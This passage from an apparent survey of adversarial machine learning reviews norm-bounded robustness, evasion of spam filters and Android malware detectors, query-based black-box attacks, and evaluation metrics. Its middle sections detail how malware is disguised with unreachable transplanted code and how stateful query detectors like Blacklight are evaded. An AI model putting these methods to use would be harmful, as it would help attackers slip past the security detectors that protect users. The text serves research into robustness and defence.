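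One network came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, its label matched theirs 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it guarantees the old label even after the digit has become a different one.

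Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test images resemble the training images. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so even the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Tramèr and colleagues got networks to agree with people more often by also training them on rotated and shifted digits, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

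The experiment used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at the time, so it doesn't show how common invariance failures are for photographs. A smaller limit doesn't fully prevent these failures, since even networks trained with $L_\infty$ limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to the altered digits than an undefended network.

### Whether attackers need small changes

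Gilmer and colleagues object to norm bounds for a different reason. They argue that few attackers have to make small changes at all, and sort attackers by what they can submit:

| The attacker may submit | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change nobody can detect | Given | They found no convincing one |
| Any change that preserves the content | Given | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
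| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Attacker's choice | A disguise that gets past cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content or function | Attacker's choice | Spam or malware |
| Anything | Attacker's choice | Unlocking a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" starts from the premise that a defence improves security only if it addresses something an attacker could do and would want to do. It observes that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, often without stating them. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random input, usually one that the classifier gets right, and may change it only within a small norm ball.

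The next premise is that these rules don't fit most real threats, including those the papers mention as motivation. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a thick border to see the fight. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Malware authors can rewrite their programs in any way that keeps them working. A subtle change may help in these cases, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't find one can use an obvious one.

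They add that norms would be a poor measure even for an attacker who needed an undetectable change, as the one-pixel shift shows. An attacker may also not need to change anything. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier. They conclude that, without knowledge of the attacker's constraints, greater robustness "has no clear relationship to security".

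A small experiment supports this conclusion. It tested the MNIST defence of Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. Changing only the background of each image, outside a margin around the digit, left the digits easy to read but reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%. In another test, which added a line across the image in a random direction, six or fewer attempts were enough to cause an error half the time.

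Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about the test set attack. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A defence that makes a few more random errors may therefore be worthwhile if attackers are common enough. In one published comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one when attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time.

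One can also defend norm bounds as a necessary test, even if few attackers need to keep their changes small. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a classifier that fails within the norm ball also fails against the freer attacker. The ball is also practical, because experimenters can assume that every image in it has the original's label, without asking people to check. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm-ball problem as a toy problem that its inventors hoped would lead to more general solutions. By 2018, Gilmer's group thought this hope had failed, because the best defences optimised the norm-ball measure directly and didn't seem to work against other kinds of change.

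The reply is sound for classifiers that fail the test, provided that the whole ball lies inside the allowed set. It gives little support to the claim that a classifier is secure because it passes, as the altered backgrounds show. The ball also doesn't always lie inside the allowed set. At an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.4, the ball around an MNIST image contains images of other digits, so a classifier can fail the test by labeling those images correctly. For malware, a ball around a feature vector may contain vectors that no working program produces.

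### From feature vectors back to real objects

A malware author has to deliver a program, not just a list of numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) examines what this requires. It calls the set of real objects the problem space, and writes $\varphi(z)=x$ for extracting the feature vector $x$ from an object $z$. An attack in feature space finds a helpful change $\delta$ to $x$, but the attacker then needs an object $z'$ with $\varphi(z')=x+\delta$.

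There is usually no formula for converting a feature vector back into an input. In the toy spam filter, many emails share a feature vector, and some vectors, such as those with fractions of words, match no email. For images, the attacker can still follow the gradient back through $\varphi$ to the pixels. For software, $\varphi$ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker has to search among real modifications.

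Pierazzi and colleagues specify the permitted modifications with four constraints. They apply these to earlier attacks, including the printed glasses of Sharif and colleagues, and to their own attack on Android malware detectors:

| Constraint | Printed glasses | Android malware |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: what can the attacker change? | Colours that a printer can reproduce | Add code, but remove none |
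| Preserved semantics: what must stay the same? | Other people still recognise the wearer | The malicious behaviour |
| Plausibility: would it look genuine to a person? | Smooth colour transitions, so the frames look like real ones | The added code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing: does it survive routine processing? | Sensitive to lighting and camera distance | Survives tools that remove redundant code |

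Each constraint needs a different kind of check. No program can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so semantics count as preserved if the modified program passes a chosen set of tests, and the guarantee depends on how good those tests are. Plausibility often requires human judges. Preprocessing covers anything other than machine learning that might undo the attack, such as image compression. For example, an earlier attack on Android detectors only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, so a defender could detect and remove permissions that the app never uses.

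The attacker then looks for a sequence of transformations $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T}\; f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)\quad\text{subject to all four constraints},$$

where $f_t$ is the score gap from the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which turns negative once the target class $t$ has the highest score.

A real modification often changes more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features, $\eta$:

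$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta.$$

Suppose a spam message contains "winner" and "click", so it scores 5 on the toy filter, one point too many to pass. Adding only "thesis" would lower the score to 2. To look natural, though, the spammer copies a whole sentence from a legitimate email. If that sentence is "The free thesis template is attached", it also adds "free", and the score rises to 6. Copying "Our thesis meeting is at noon" instead adds "meeting", and the score falls to 0. The spammer therefore has to consider the combined effect of all the words in a sentence, as a malware author does with everything in an added piece of code.

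Two theorems relate real attacks to attacks in feature space. The first is that a real attack can exist only if some feature-space attack succeeds under the limits that the real constraints imply. The second is that a real attack does exist if the attacker can also turn every permitted change of features into a valid object. Image attackers come close to meeting the second condition because they can set each pixel independently, but malware authors usually don't.

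A successful attack on feature vectors doesn't prove that anyone can build the corresponding file, and a failed one rules out a real attack only if the feature-space limits allow every change the attacker could make. The earlier Android attack changed at most 20 features, but in Pierazzi and colleagues' experiment, evading a hardened detector took more than 50 on average. A defence that stopped every attack changing up to 20 features could still let those apps through.

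### Evading an Android malware detector

The attack targeted DREBIN, a linear classifier that works much like the toy spam filter. Its features record whether an app contains particular elements, such as permissions, web addresses and components. The attack also targeted Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to lower the score by the same amount. The attacker had complete knowledge of both classifiers.

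The attack builds each disguised app in three stages:

1. It takes the features that count most strongly towards "legitimate" and finds real apps that contain them. From these apps it extracts the relevant code, together with everything that code needs to work.
2. It inserts each extracted piece into a minimal app to measure the side-effect features, and discards any piece that makes an app look more malicious overall.
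3. It adds the most helpful pieces to the malware until the predicted score is low enough. Each piece may bring at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

The added code is guarded by conditions that are never true when the app runs, so it doesn't affect what the app does. These conditions are hard for an automatic analyser to resolve, which keeps it from removing the code as unreachable.

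The data consisted of 152,632 legitimate and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, of which a random 34% served as the test set. Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90%, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69%. Pierazzi and colleagues tried to disguise only the detected apps. In one version of the attack they stopped as soon as an app passed, and in the other they continued until its score was typical of legitimate apps:

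| Classifier | Goal | Apps modified without a software error | Modified apps that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just pass | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Typical score | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just pass | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Typical score | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool failed. Counting these as failures gives success rates between 73.3% and 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker might fix. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

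The evidence that the disguised malware still worked is weaker. The method should preserve the malware's behaviour because it only adds code that never runs. Installing and starting each app on an emulator, which was the practical check, would reveal a badly damaged app but not a malicious function that had stopped working.

The attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade DREBIN. But the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN in size and other general statistics, and most stayed within the normal range for legitimate apps. One piece of transplanted code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features overstates the attacker's effort.

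A defender can also use the constraints. Since this attacker only adds code, a classifier whose malware score never falls when an app gains features would stop the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test of such a classifier on Windows malware, where it produced many false positives and reduced the detection rate by 13% on average. They also suggest that an attacker could evade it by starting with a legitimate app and adding as little malicious code as possible, though they had not tried this.

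## What the attacker knows and how many queries it needs

Pierazzi and colleagues assumed that their malware author had complete knowledge of both detectors, and Dalvi and colleagues assumed the same of their spammer. Most real attackers know much less, but they can often send the classifier inputs, called queries, and learn from its answers. The number of queries they need measures how much protection the owner gets from keeping the classifier secret.

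### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is in between and may, for example, know a network's architecture but not its parameters, or know which features a detector uses and have data similar to its training data. For the toy spam filter, a white-box attacker has the table of weights and the threshold, a gray-box attacker might have only the list of six words, and a black-box attacker can only send messages and see which ones arrive.

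The main reason to test against a white-box attacker is to find the worst case. Any disguise a black-box attacker could find by trial and error is also available to someone who knows the weights. If no disguise in the allowed set works, the classifier is safe from both attackers. Attackers may also learn the details of a secret classifier, and some classifiers were never secret. For example, anyone can download SpamAssassin and read its default scores.

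Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, object that it is unrealistic to assume attackers have perfect knowledge. Attackers must combine what they already know with observation and experiment. A white-box test can therefore make a filter look useless even when few spammers could carry out the attack. An owner who relies on that test may give up accuracy for protection the filter doesn't need.

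A white-box test overstates the risk more when an attacker needs more queries to make up for missing knowledge. The overstatement is small if a few thousand test emails are enough to find a disguise almost as good as the best one, but if it takes billions, secrecy is a real defence.

An attack can also make poor use of full knowledge. In the PDF experiment, for example, gradient descent stalled where the neural networks' scores were flat. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that when a white-box model's gradients are hard to compute, researchers often test it with attacks that need only the classifier's answers.

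### Lowd and Meek's problem

Lowd and Meek ask how many queries an attacker needs to find a cheap disguise. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it doesn't, can submit any feature vector, and sees only whether the classifier flags it. A cost function $a(x)$ measures how much worse $x$ is for the attacker than the ideal input $x^a$, such as the advertisement as first written. If $f(x)=0$ means that the classifier doesn't flag $x$, the minimal adversarial cost is

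$$\mathrm{MAC}(f,a)=\min_{x:\,f(x)=0} a(x).$$

This is the cost of Dalvi and colleagues' minimum cost camouflage, but the attacker must now find that camouflage without knowing $f$. An attacker may also accept an unflagged input that costs at most $k$ times the minimum.

A family of classifiers is "ACRE $k$-learnable" if some method always finds such an input with a polynomial number of queries. (ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering.) Polynomial means the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. With 300 words, each present or absent, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ possible messages, but a method that needs $n^2$ queries for $n$ words would need 90,000.

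Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. Suppose a filter lets only two messages through and the attacker already has the worse one. The filter's answers don't help locate the better one, so the attacker can find it only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages. If a filter instead flags a message only when it meets every condition on a list, such as containing "winner" and not containing "thesis", the attacker can learn the list in $n$ queries. The attacker starts with a flagged message and changes one feature at a time, restoring it before changing the next. A feature is on the list if changing it gets the message through.

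Lowd and Meek concentrate on linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes, and on costs that add up over the features:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|.$$

Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker knows what the features are and can submit any combination of them, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. Vassilev and colleagues' term for this kind of problem is gray-box.

### Finding a word that matters

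The search for the weights begins with a sign witness, a pair of inputs that differ in only one feature and that the classifier labels differently. The pair shows whether that feature's weight is positive or negative.

The attacker starts with the toy spam containing "free", "winner" and "click" and changes it, one word at a time, into a legitimate message that contains none of the six listed words. Removing "free" lowers the score from 9 to 5, so the filter still flags the message. Then removing "winner" lowers it to 2, and the message passes. The attacker doesn't see these scores, but does see that the filter blocks "winner" and "click" together and lets "click" through alone, so the weight of "winner" must be positive.

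Removing "free" didn't change the classifier's answer, so the attacker has learned nothing definite about that word, even though it has the largest weight. For a classifier with $n$ features, this procedure takes at most $n$ queries, because the answer has to change somewhere between the two starting inputs.

### Features that can change gradually

If features can take any value, the attacker can use a sign witness to measure all the other weights. Suppose the toy filter accepted fractions of words:

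1. The attacker adjusts the amount of "winner" by binary search until the message only just passes, with a score of almost exactly 4.
2. The attacker then lowers "winner" by 1. This takes the score to 1, which is 3 points below the threshold, because the weight of "winner" is 3.
3. For each of the other words, the attacker measures how far its value has to move before the filter flags the message again. "Free" has to rise by 3/4, "click" has to rise by 3/2, and "thesis" has to fall by 1.

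The weights are inversely proportional to these distances. If the weight of "winner" is set to 1, the others are 4/3 for "free", 2/3 for "click" and −1 for "thesis". The attacker still doesn't know that "winner" counts for 3 points but doesn't need to, since multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary.

Once the attacker knows the relative weights, the cheapest disguise changes only one feature. Each unit of cost spent on feature $i$ removes $|w_i|/a_i$ points, so the attacker spends everything on the feature with the highest ratio. If all changes cost the same, that feature is "free", which has to fall by 5/4 to bring the original spam from 9 to 4. (No real message contains a negative amount of a word, so this solution makes sense only for features without such limits.)

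Each extra query in a binary search halves the remaining error but never eliminates it. Lowd and Meek use this to prove that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE $(1+\varepsilon)$-learnable for any $\varepsilon>0$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the attacker finds an input that evades the classifier and has an adversarial cost at most 1% above the minimum.

### Words that are either present or absent

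This method doesn't work for features that can only be on or off, because the attacker can't approach the boundary gradually. Even finding out whether a word matters can be hard. In the toy filter, "invoice" has a weight of −1, so adding it changes the answer only if the other words score exactly 5. Only two of their 32 combinations do: "winner" with "click", and "free" with "winner" and "meeting".

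Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a sign witness exists for a given feature is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. If the numbers are 5, 7, 12 and 20 and the target is 19, one can build a filter with a threshold of 19, four words with these weights, and a fifth word with a weight of 0.5. The fifth word changes the answer only if the others score exactly 19, as they do when the message contains just the words with weights 7 and 12. A fast way to tell whether such a word matters would therefore solve every subset sum problem quickly.

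The attacker can get round this difficulty, because finding a cheap disguise doesn't require knowing every weight. Lowd and Meek assume that every changed word costs 1. Their method starts with the unflagged message and brings it closer to the ideal advertisement in two ways:

- It undoes any change that the message doesn't need in order to pass.
- It replaces any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes.

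Suppose the toy spammer starts with a legitimate message that contains "invoice", "meeting" and "thesis" and differs from the advertisement in all six words. Putting back "free", "winner" and "click" one at a time raises the score from −6 to 3, and each version passes. Removing "invoice" raises it to 4, which still passes. Also removing either "meeting" or "thesis" gets the message blocked, so both stay. None of the four other possible changes can replace these two words, so the search stops after ten different queries. The spammer has disguised the advertisement with two changes, which is the minimum.

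In general, the search may return a disguise with up to twice the minimum number of changes. To see why it can't return one with more, suppose that a disguise needs to remove $u$ points and that the smallest one does so with $m$ changes. At least one of these changes removes $u/m$ points or more. Now suppose the search has stopped at a disguise with more than $2m$ changes. Every change must be necessary, so if any one is left out, the rest remove fewer than $u$ points. The rest contain at least $m$ separate pairs, so at least one pair removes fewer than $u/m$ points. The attacker could replace that pair with the change that removes the most points in the smallest disguise, so the search should not have stopped. The full proof also deals with changes that the two disguises have in common.

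The proof for on/off features applies only if all changes cost the same. This restriction is serious because a spammer would rather add a harmless word than delete the name of the product. In the toy example, removing "free" and "winner" also takes two changes, but with the unequal costs from the earlier section it costs 6 instead of 2.

### An experiment with Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear spam filters that learned their weights from 500,000 Hotmail messages, one by naive Bayes and the other by maximum entropy. Each had almost 290,000 on/off features. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 10% of legitimate mail, though they say this rate is somewhat overestimated because volunteers labelled their mail inconsistently.

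The simulated spammer could send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked. The spammer didn't know all the features, and mostly worked from a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words or 1,000 random words. For each combination of filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran the search 1,000 times:

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
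|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median disguise was within 17% of the minimum cost in every row, and the worst was 50% above it, although the theorem allows 100%. Random words worked about as well as common ones, so the spammer needed little prior knowledge of the filter. The naive Bayes filter took more queries because it had fewer large weights, so the spammer had to change more words to get past it and the search had to cover more changes.

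These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a sign witness (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy). At this stage, the spammer could change only words in the message body, and other features sometimes determined the classification. Lowd and Meek expect that starting from a different pair of messages would usually solve the problem.

The experiment supports the case for white-box testing, because an attacker who started without the weights came close to the best possible disguise. But even 9,000 test emails for one advertisement is a lot to send to a live filter unnoticed. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and say that knowledge of spam could reduce the number significantly. They leave open whether the results would still be useful after the filter retrains.

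### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

The method for continuous features measures every weight, which amounts to reconstructing the decision boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) shows that an attacker can evade a classifier without reconstructing its boundary, even when the boundary is curved. The results apply to convex-inducing classifiers, which divide feature space into two regions, at least one of them convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, and so is an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere and flags everything outside.

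Reconstructing a general convex region can require exponentially many queries in the number of features. But the attacker only needs to find one point on the desired side of the boundary that is close to the original input, and can do this without learning the whole boundary.

Suppose the flagged region is convex and the cost is Lowd and Meek's sum over features. With two features, the points with cost at most $C$ form a diamond around the ideal input. With $D$ features, the shape has $2D$ corners, and each corner changes only one feature. If the classifier flags all the corners, by convexity it flags everything between them, so the lowest-cost disguise has a cost above $C$. If any corner passes, the attacker has a disguise with cost $C$. The attacker can therefore narrow down the minimum cost by trying different values of $C$.

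In the toy filter with fractions of words and equal costs, the filter flags all 12 corners at $C=1$, since the best single change only lowers the score to 5. At $C=2$, lowering "free" by 2 gives a score of 1, which passes. The next value to try is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{1\times2}\approx1.41$, where a corner passes with a score of about 3.3. The filter flags every corner at 1.19, the geometric mean of 1 and 1.41. The minimum is therefore between 1.19 and 1.41, and its exact value is 1.25.

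If the attacker knows at the start that the minimum lies between $C^+$ and $C^-$, the number of rounds needed to get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ is

$$L=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil.$$

With 100 features, a minimum known to lie between 1 and 1,024, and a tolerance of 10%, this takes seven rounds of at most 200 queries each, or at most 1,400 in total. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least as many queries as there are features, which is 100 here. They propose a refined search whose query count grows with $\sqrt{L}\,D$ instead of $LD$, but in this example its upper bound is also about 1,400 queries.

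The search is much harder if the accepted region is the convex one, as with the anomaly detector. The diamond can then touch the accepted region between two corners while the detector flags every corner. Nelson and colleagues' method takes a random walk through the accepted region to collect sample points. If none is close enough to the attacker's original input, the method cuts off a part of the region that can't contain a closer point and samples again from what remains. The number of queries is polynomial, growing roughly with $D^5$, but for 100 features that is about 10 billion, so we can infer little from the theorem about what an attacker could do in practice.

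The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures changes to the input. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the paper, shows that if the flagged region is convex and changes are measured by ordinary straight-line distance, finding a near-optimal disguise can take exponentially many queries.

Nelson and colleagues list several obstacles to using these methods on real systems. The attacker may not know all the features or may get unreliable answers, and every query has to be a real object, such as an email, with the desired feature vector. The proofs also assume that the classifier stays the same during the search.

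### Searching with scores or with decisions

Neural networks generally don't divide feature space into convex regions, so these guarantees don't apply to them. Attackers can still search by trial and error, and the difficulty depends on what the classifier reveals.

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees a confidence score with each answer. If the toy filter reported its scores, the attacker could learn every weight with seven queries, one for the original message and one with each of the six words added or removed. For a network with a curved boundary, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the score changes, then search much as in a white-box gradient attack.

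In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final class. Many such attacks start with an input from another class and look for the nearest point on the boundary:

1. Choose a direction from the original image towards an image that the classifier puts in another class.
2. Find the distance to the boundary in that direction by binary search.
3. Change the direction slightly and check whether the boundary is now closer.
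4. Keep the better direction and repeat.

According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later attacks reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They compared several of these attacks on a network that classifies photographs. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the median change down to an $L_2$ distance of 10 or an $L_\infty$ distance of 8 brightness levels out of 255. A query is flagged if the network puts it in the class the attacker wants to escape.

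| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $L_2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | $L_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | $L_2$ | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | $L_2$ | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | $L_\infty$ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | $L_\infty$ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, citing one paper on Bayesian optimisation. In this table, only RayS needs so few. This NIST figure is therefore better read as what a good attack can achieve under favourable conditions than as a typical number for any classifier and any limit on the change to the input.

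### Transfer from a surrogate model

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the resulting input to the real classifier. Some attackers label the surrogate's training data by querying the target. Others train several surrogates without querying the target, hoping that it will misclassify an input that all the surrogates misclassify.

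An attack developed on a surrogate model often works on the target because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that success depends mainly on the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. They also report that researchers trained a model to imitate Proofpoint's email protection system, then used what they learned from it to evade the system.

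Transfer weakens the argument that a black-box attacker knows too little to be dangerous. An attacker who can guess the features and collect similar data can develop much of the attack offline on a substitute model, where the defender can't see or limit the queries.

### When being caught is expensive

Counting all queries equally makes sense for an attacker who pays a fixed price for each one. On a social network, however, uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, while uploading one that the filter recognises as forbidden can get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's cost as

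$$Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of being flagged. By this measure, existing attacks are wasteful, since at least half of their queries in the table are flagged.

Much of the waste comes from binary search, which keeps jumping back and forth across the boundary. The attacker could instead start on the safe side and move towards the original image in small steps until the filter flags it. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and try every floor, while someone with two can first go up in large steps and then check the last interval floor by floor.

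For a distance divided into 1,000 steps, the three searches compare roughly as follows:

| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 on average |
| Large steps, then small | Up to 63 | 2 |
| Small steps only | Up to 1,000 | 1 |

Binary search is the best of the three methods if being flagged is as bad for the attacker as making fewer than about 18 ordinary queries. The two-stage search is best if that number is between about 18 and 940, and taking only small steps is best above that.

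The same trick doesn't help when the attacker only checks whether a new direction is better. That takes a single query, and about half of these queries get flagged whatever the attacker does. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in many random directions, whereas Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump only check which side of the boundary a point is on. OPT needs more queries in total, but it can make each measurement with one flagged query, so its stealthy version needed fewer flagged queries than the original versions of the other two.

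A stealthy version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries in three tests, less than half as many as the original, but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. Among attacks that limit the $L_2$ distance, the stealthiest reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that stealthy $L_2$ attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as harmful to the attacker as an unflagged one.

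They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. Stealthy RayS needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32 brightness levels, while ordinary RayS needed 172. The changes were noticeable but didn't alter what the pictures showed. The detector's owner charged the same for every query and expected to receive such pictures, so it didn't suspend the attacker. If a platform closed an account after ten flagged uploads, an attacker who needed 79 would use eight accounts for each picture. This would deter many people, but perhaps not someone who can buy accounts in bulk.

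*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the stealthy attacks give no weight to unflagged queries. Some make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which can also be expensive. The paper proposes attacks that can be adjusted to any relative weight of flagged and unflagged queries. An attacker who doesn't know how a platform punishes flagged uploads would still have to guess that weight.

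### Watching for a series of similar queries

A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier queries and looks for the many slightly different versions of the same input that a search usually produces. It can therefore detect a search even if most of the queries pass the filter. Blacklight, one of the best known, computes a set of short codes, called a fingerprint, from each query and raises an alarm when a new fingerprint matches an earlier one too closely.

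*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that the Blacklight defence detected one competing attack 95% of the time and the others every time. The paper's own attack reportedly evades Blacklight by adding enough randomness to its queries to keep their fingerprints from matching. These results suggest that Blacklight is much less effective against attackers who take it into account than against those who ignore it.

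*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) proposes a stricter detector and tests it against OARS, an attack designed to adapt to stateful defences. OARS still fooled the classifier, but only by adding a large amount of noise to the inputs, which the paper says defeats the purpose of the attack. The paper also argues that any other attempt to evade the detector would need similarly large changes.

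That conclusion doesn't apply to the many attackers who, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out, don't need to keep their changes small. The argument about other attacks is also a prediction. Blacklight's history is a reason to be cautious about it, since attacks designed with a stateful detector in mind can behave very differently from the attacks the detector was first tested on.

An attacker who prepares the input on a surrogate and submits only the finished version leaves few queries for monitoring to analyze. But if that version fails, the attacker has to revise and resubmit it, and each new attempt adds to the series of queries that the detector is looking for.

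## How attacks and defences are evaluated

The results for Blacklight suggest that a robustness figure depends as much on the attack as on the classifier. It also depends on what the experimenters choose to count.

### Success rates, distances and curves

The attack success rate is the share of inputs, correctly classified at first, that the attacker moves into the wrong region. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the classifier still gets right. The two can rank classifiers differently. In this invented example, two malware detectors face the same 100 malicious files, and an attacker may make up to 10 changes to each file:

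| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Files caught before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Of these, files that evade after the attack | 36 | 12 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy under attack | 54% | 48% |

The measures are related by

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

B has the lower attack success rate, but its owner ends up with more malware because B misses 40 malware files that nobody has disguised. Accuracy under attack includes these misses but doesn't separate them from the attacker's successes. Both figures also apply to only one limit on the number of changes, so they don't measure performance against an attacker who can make 11 changes.

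A third measure is the smallest change that succeeds, usually averaged over many inputs. The average can hide inputs that are easy to attack. If half the files need one change and half need 39, the average is 20, the same as if every file needed 20. A large relative increase in the average can also make little practical difference. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector that increased the average distance to an adversarial image by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

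A security evaluation curve plots performance against the strength of the attack, so evaluators don't have to choose a single limit on attack strength. Biggio and colleagues used such curves to choose a spam filter. They trained eight linear filters on 10,000 emails, using two learning methods and four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and tested them on the next 10,000 emails. The simulated spammer knew each filter's weights and could add or disguise a limited number of words per message.

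Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so ordinary performance alone gave an owner no basis for choosing between them. Their performance fell at very different rates as the spammer changed more words. One filter with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. Even so, changing 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter, was enough to get all the spam through.

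Curves can also show that a defence works only against weak attacks. Biggio and Roli describe a robot that recognises 28 objects, such as cups and detergents. One version of its classifier rejects images that are too far from anything in the training data. The rejection rule helped against small changes to the images but not against larger ones, and it caused a few more mistakes on unaltered images.

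The curve of accuracy against the limit on input changes also helps check the attack. If the limit is loose enough, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should eventually fall to zero. Accuracy should never rise as the limit grows, because a looser limit still allows the smaller changes. A curve that rises or levels off above zero suggests that the attack is searching poorly.

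### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

The share of attacks that a detector catches depends on its threshold. Researchers therefore often compare detectors across all thresholds by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate and measuring the area under the curve (AUC or AUROC). This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate input. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

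A high area doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful when false positives must be rare. Suppose two detectors each score 1,000 legitimate prompts and 100 attacks (the numbers are again invented). Detector A scores 50 legitimate prompts above every attack and the other 950 below every attack. Detector B scores 50 attacks above every legitimate prompt, and its scores for the other 50 attacks have the same distribution as its scores for legitimate prompts.

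| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Attacks caught at 1% false positives | 0% | About 50% |
| Attacks caught at 5% false positives | 100% | About 52% |

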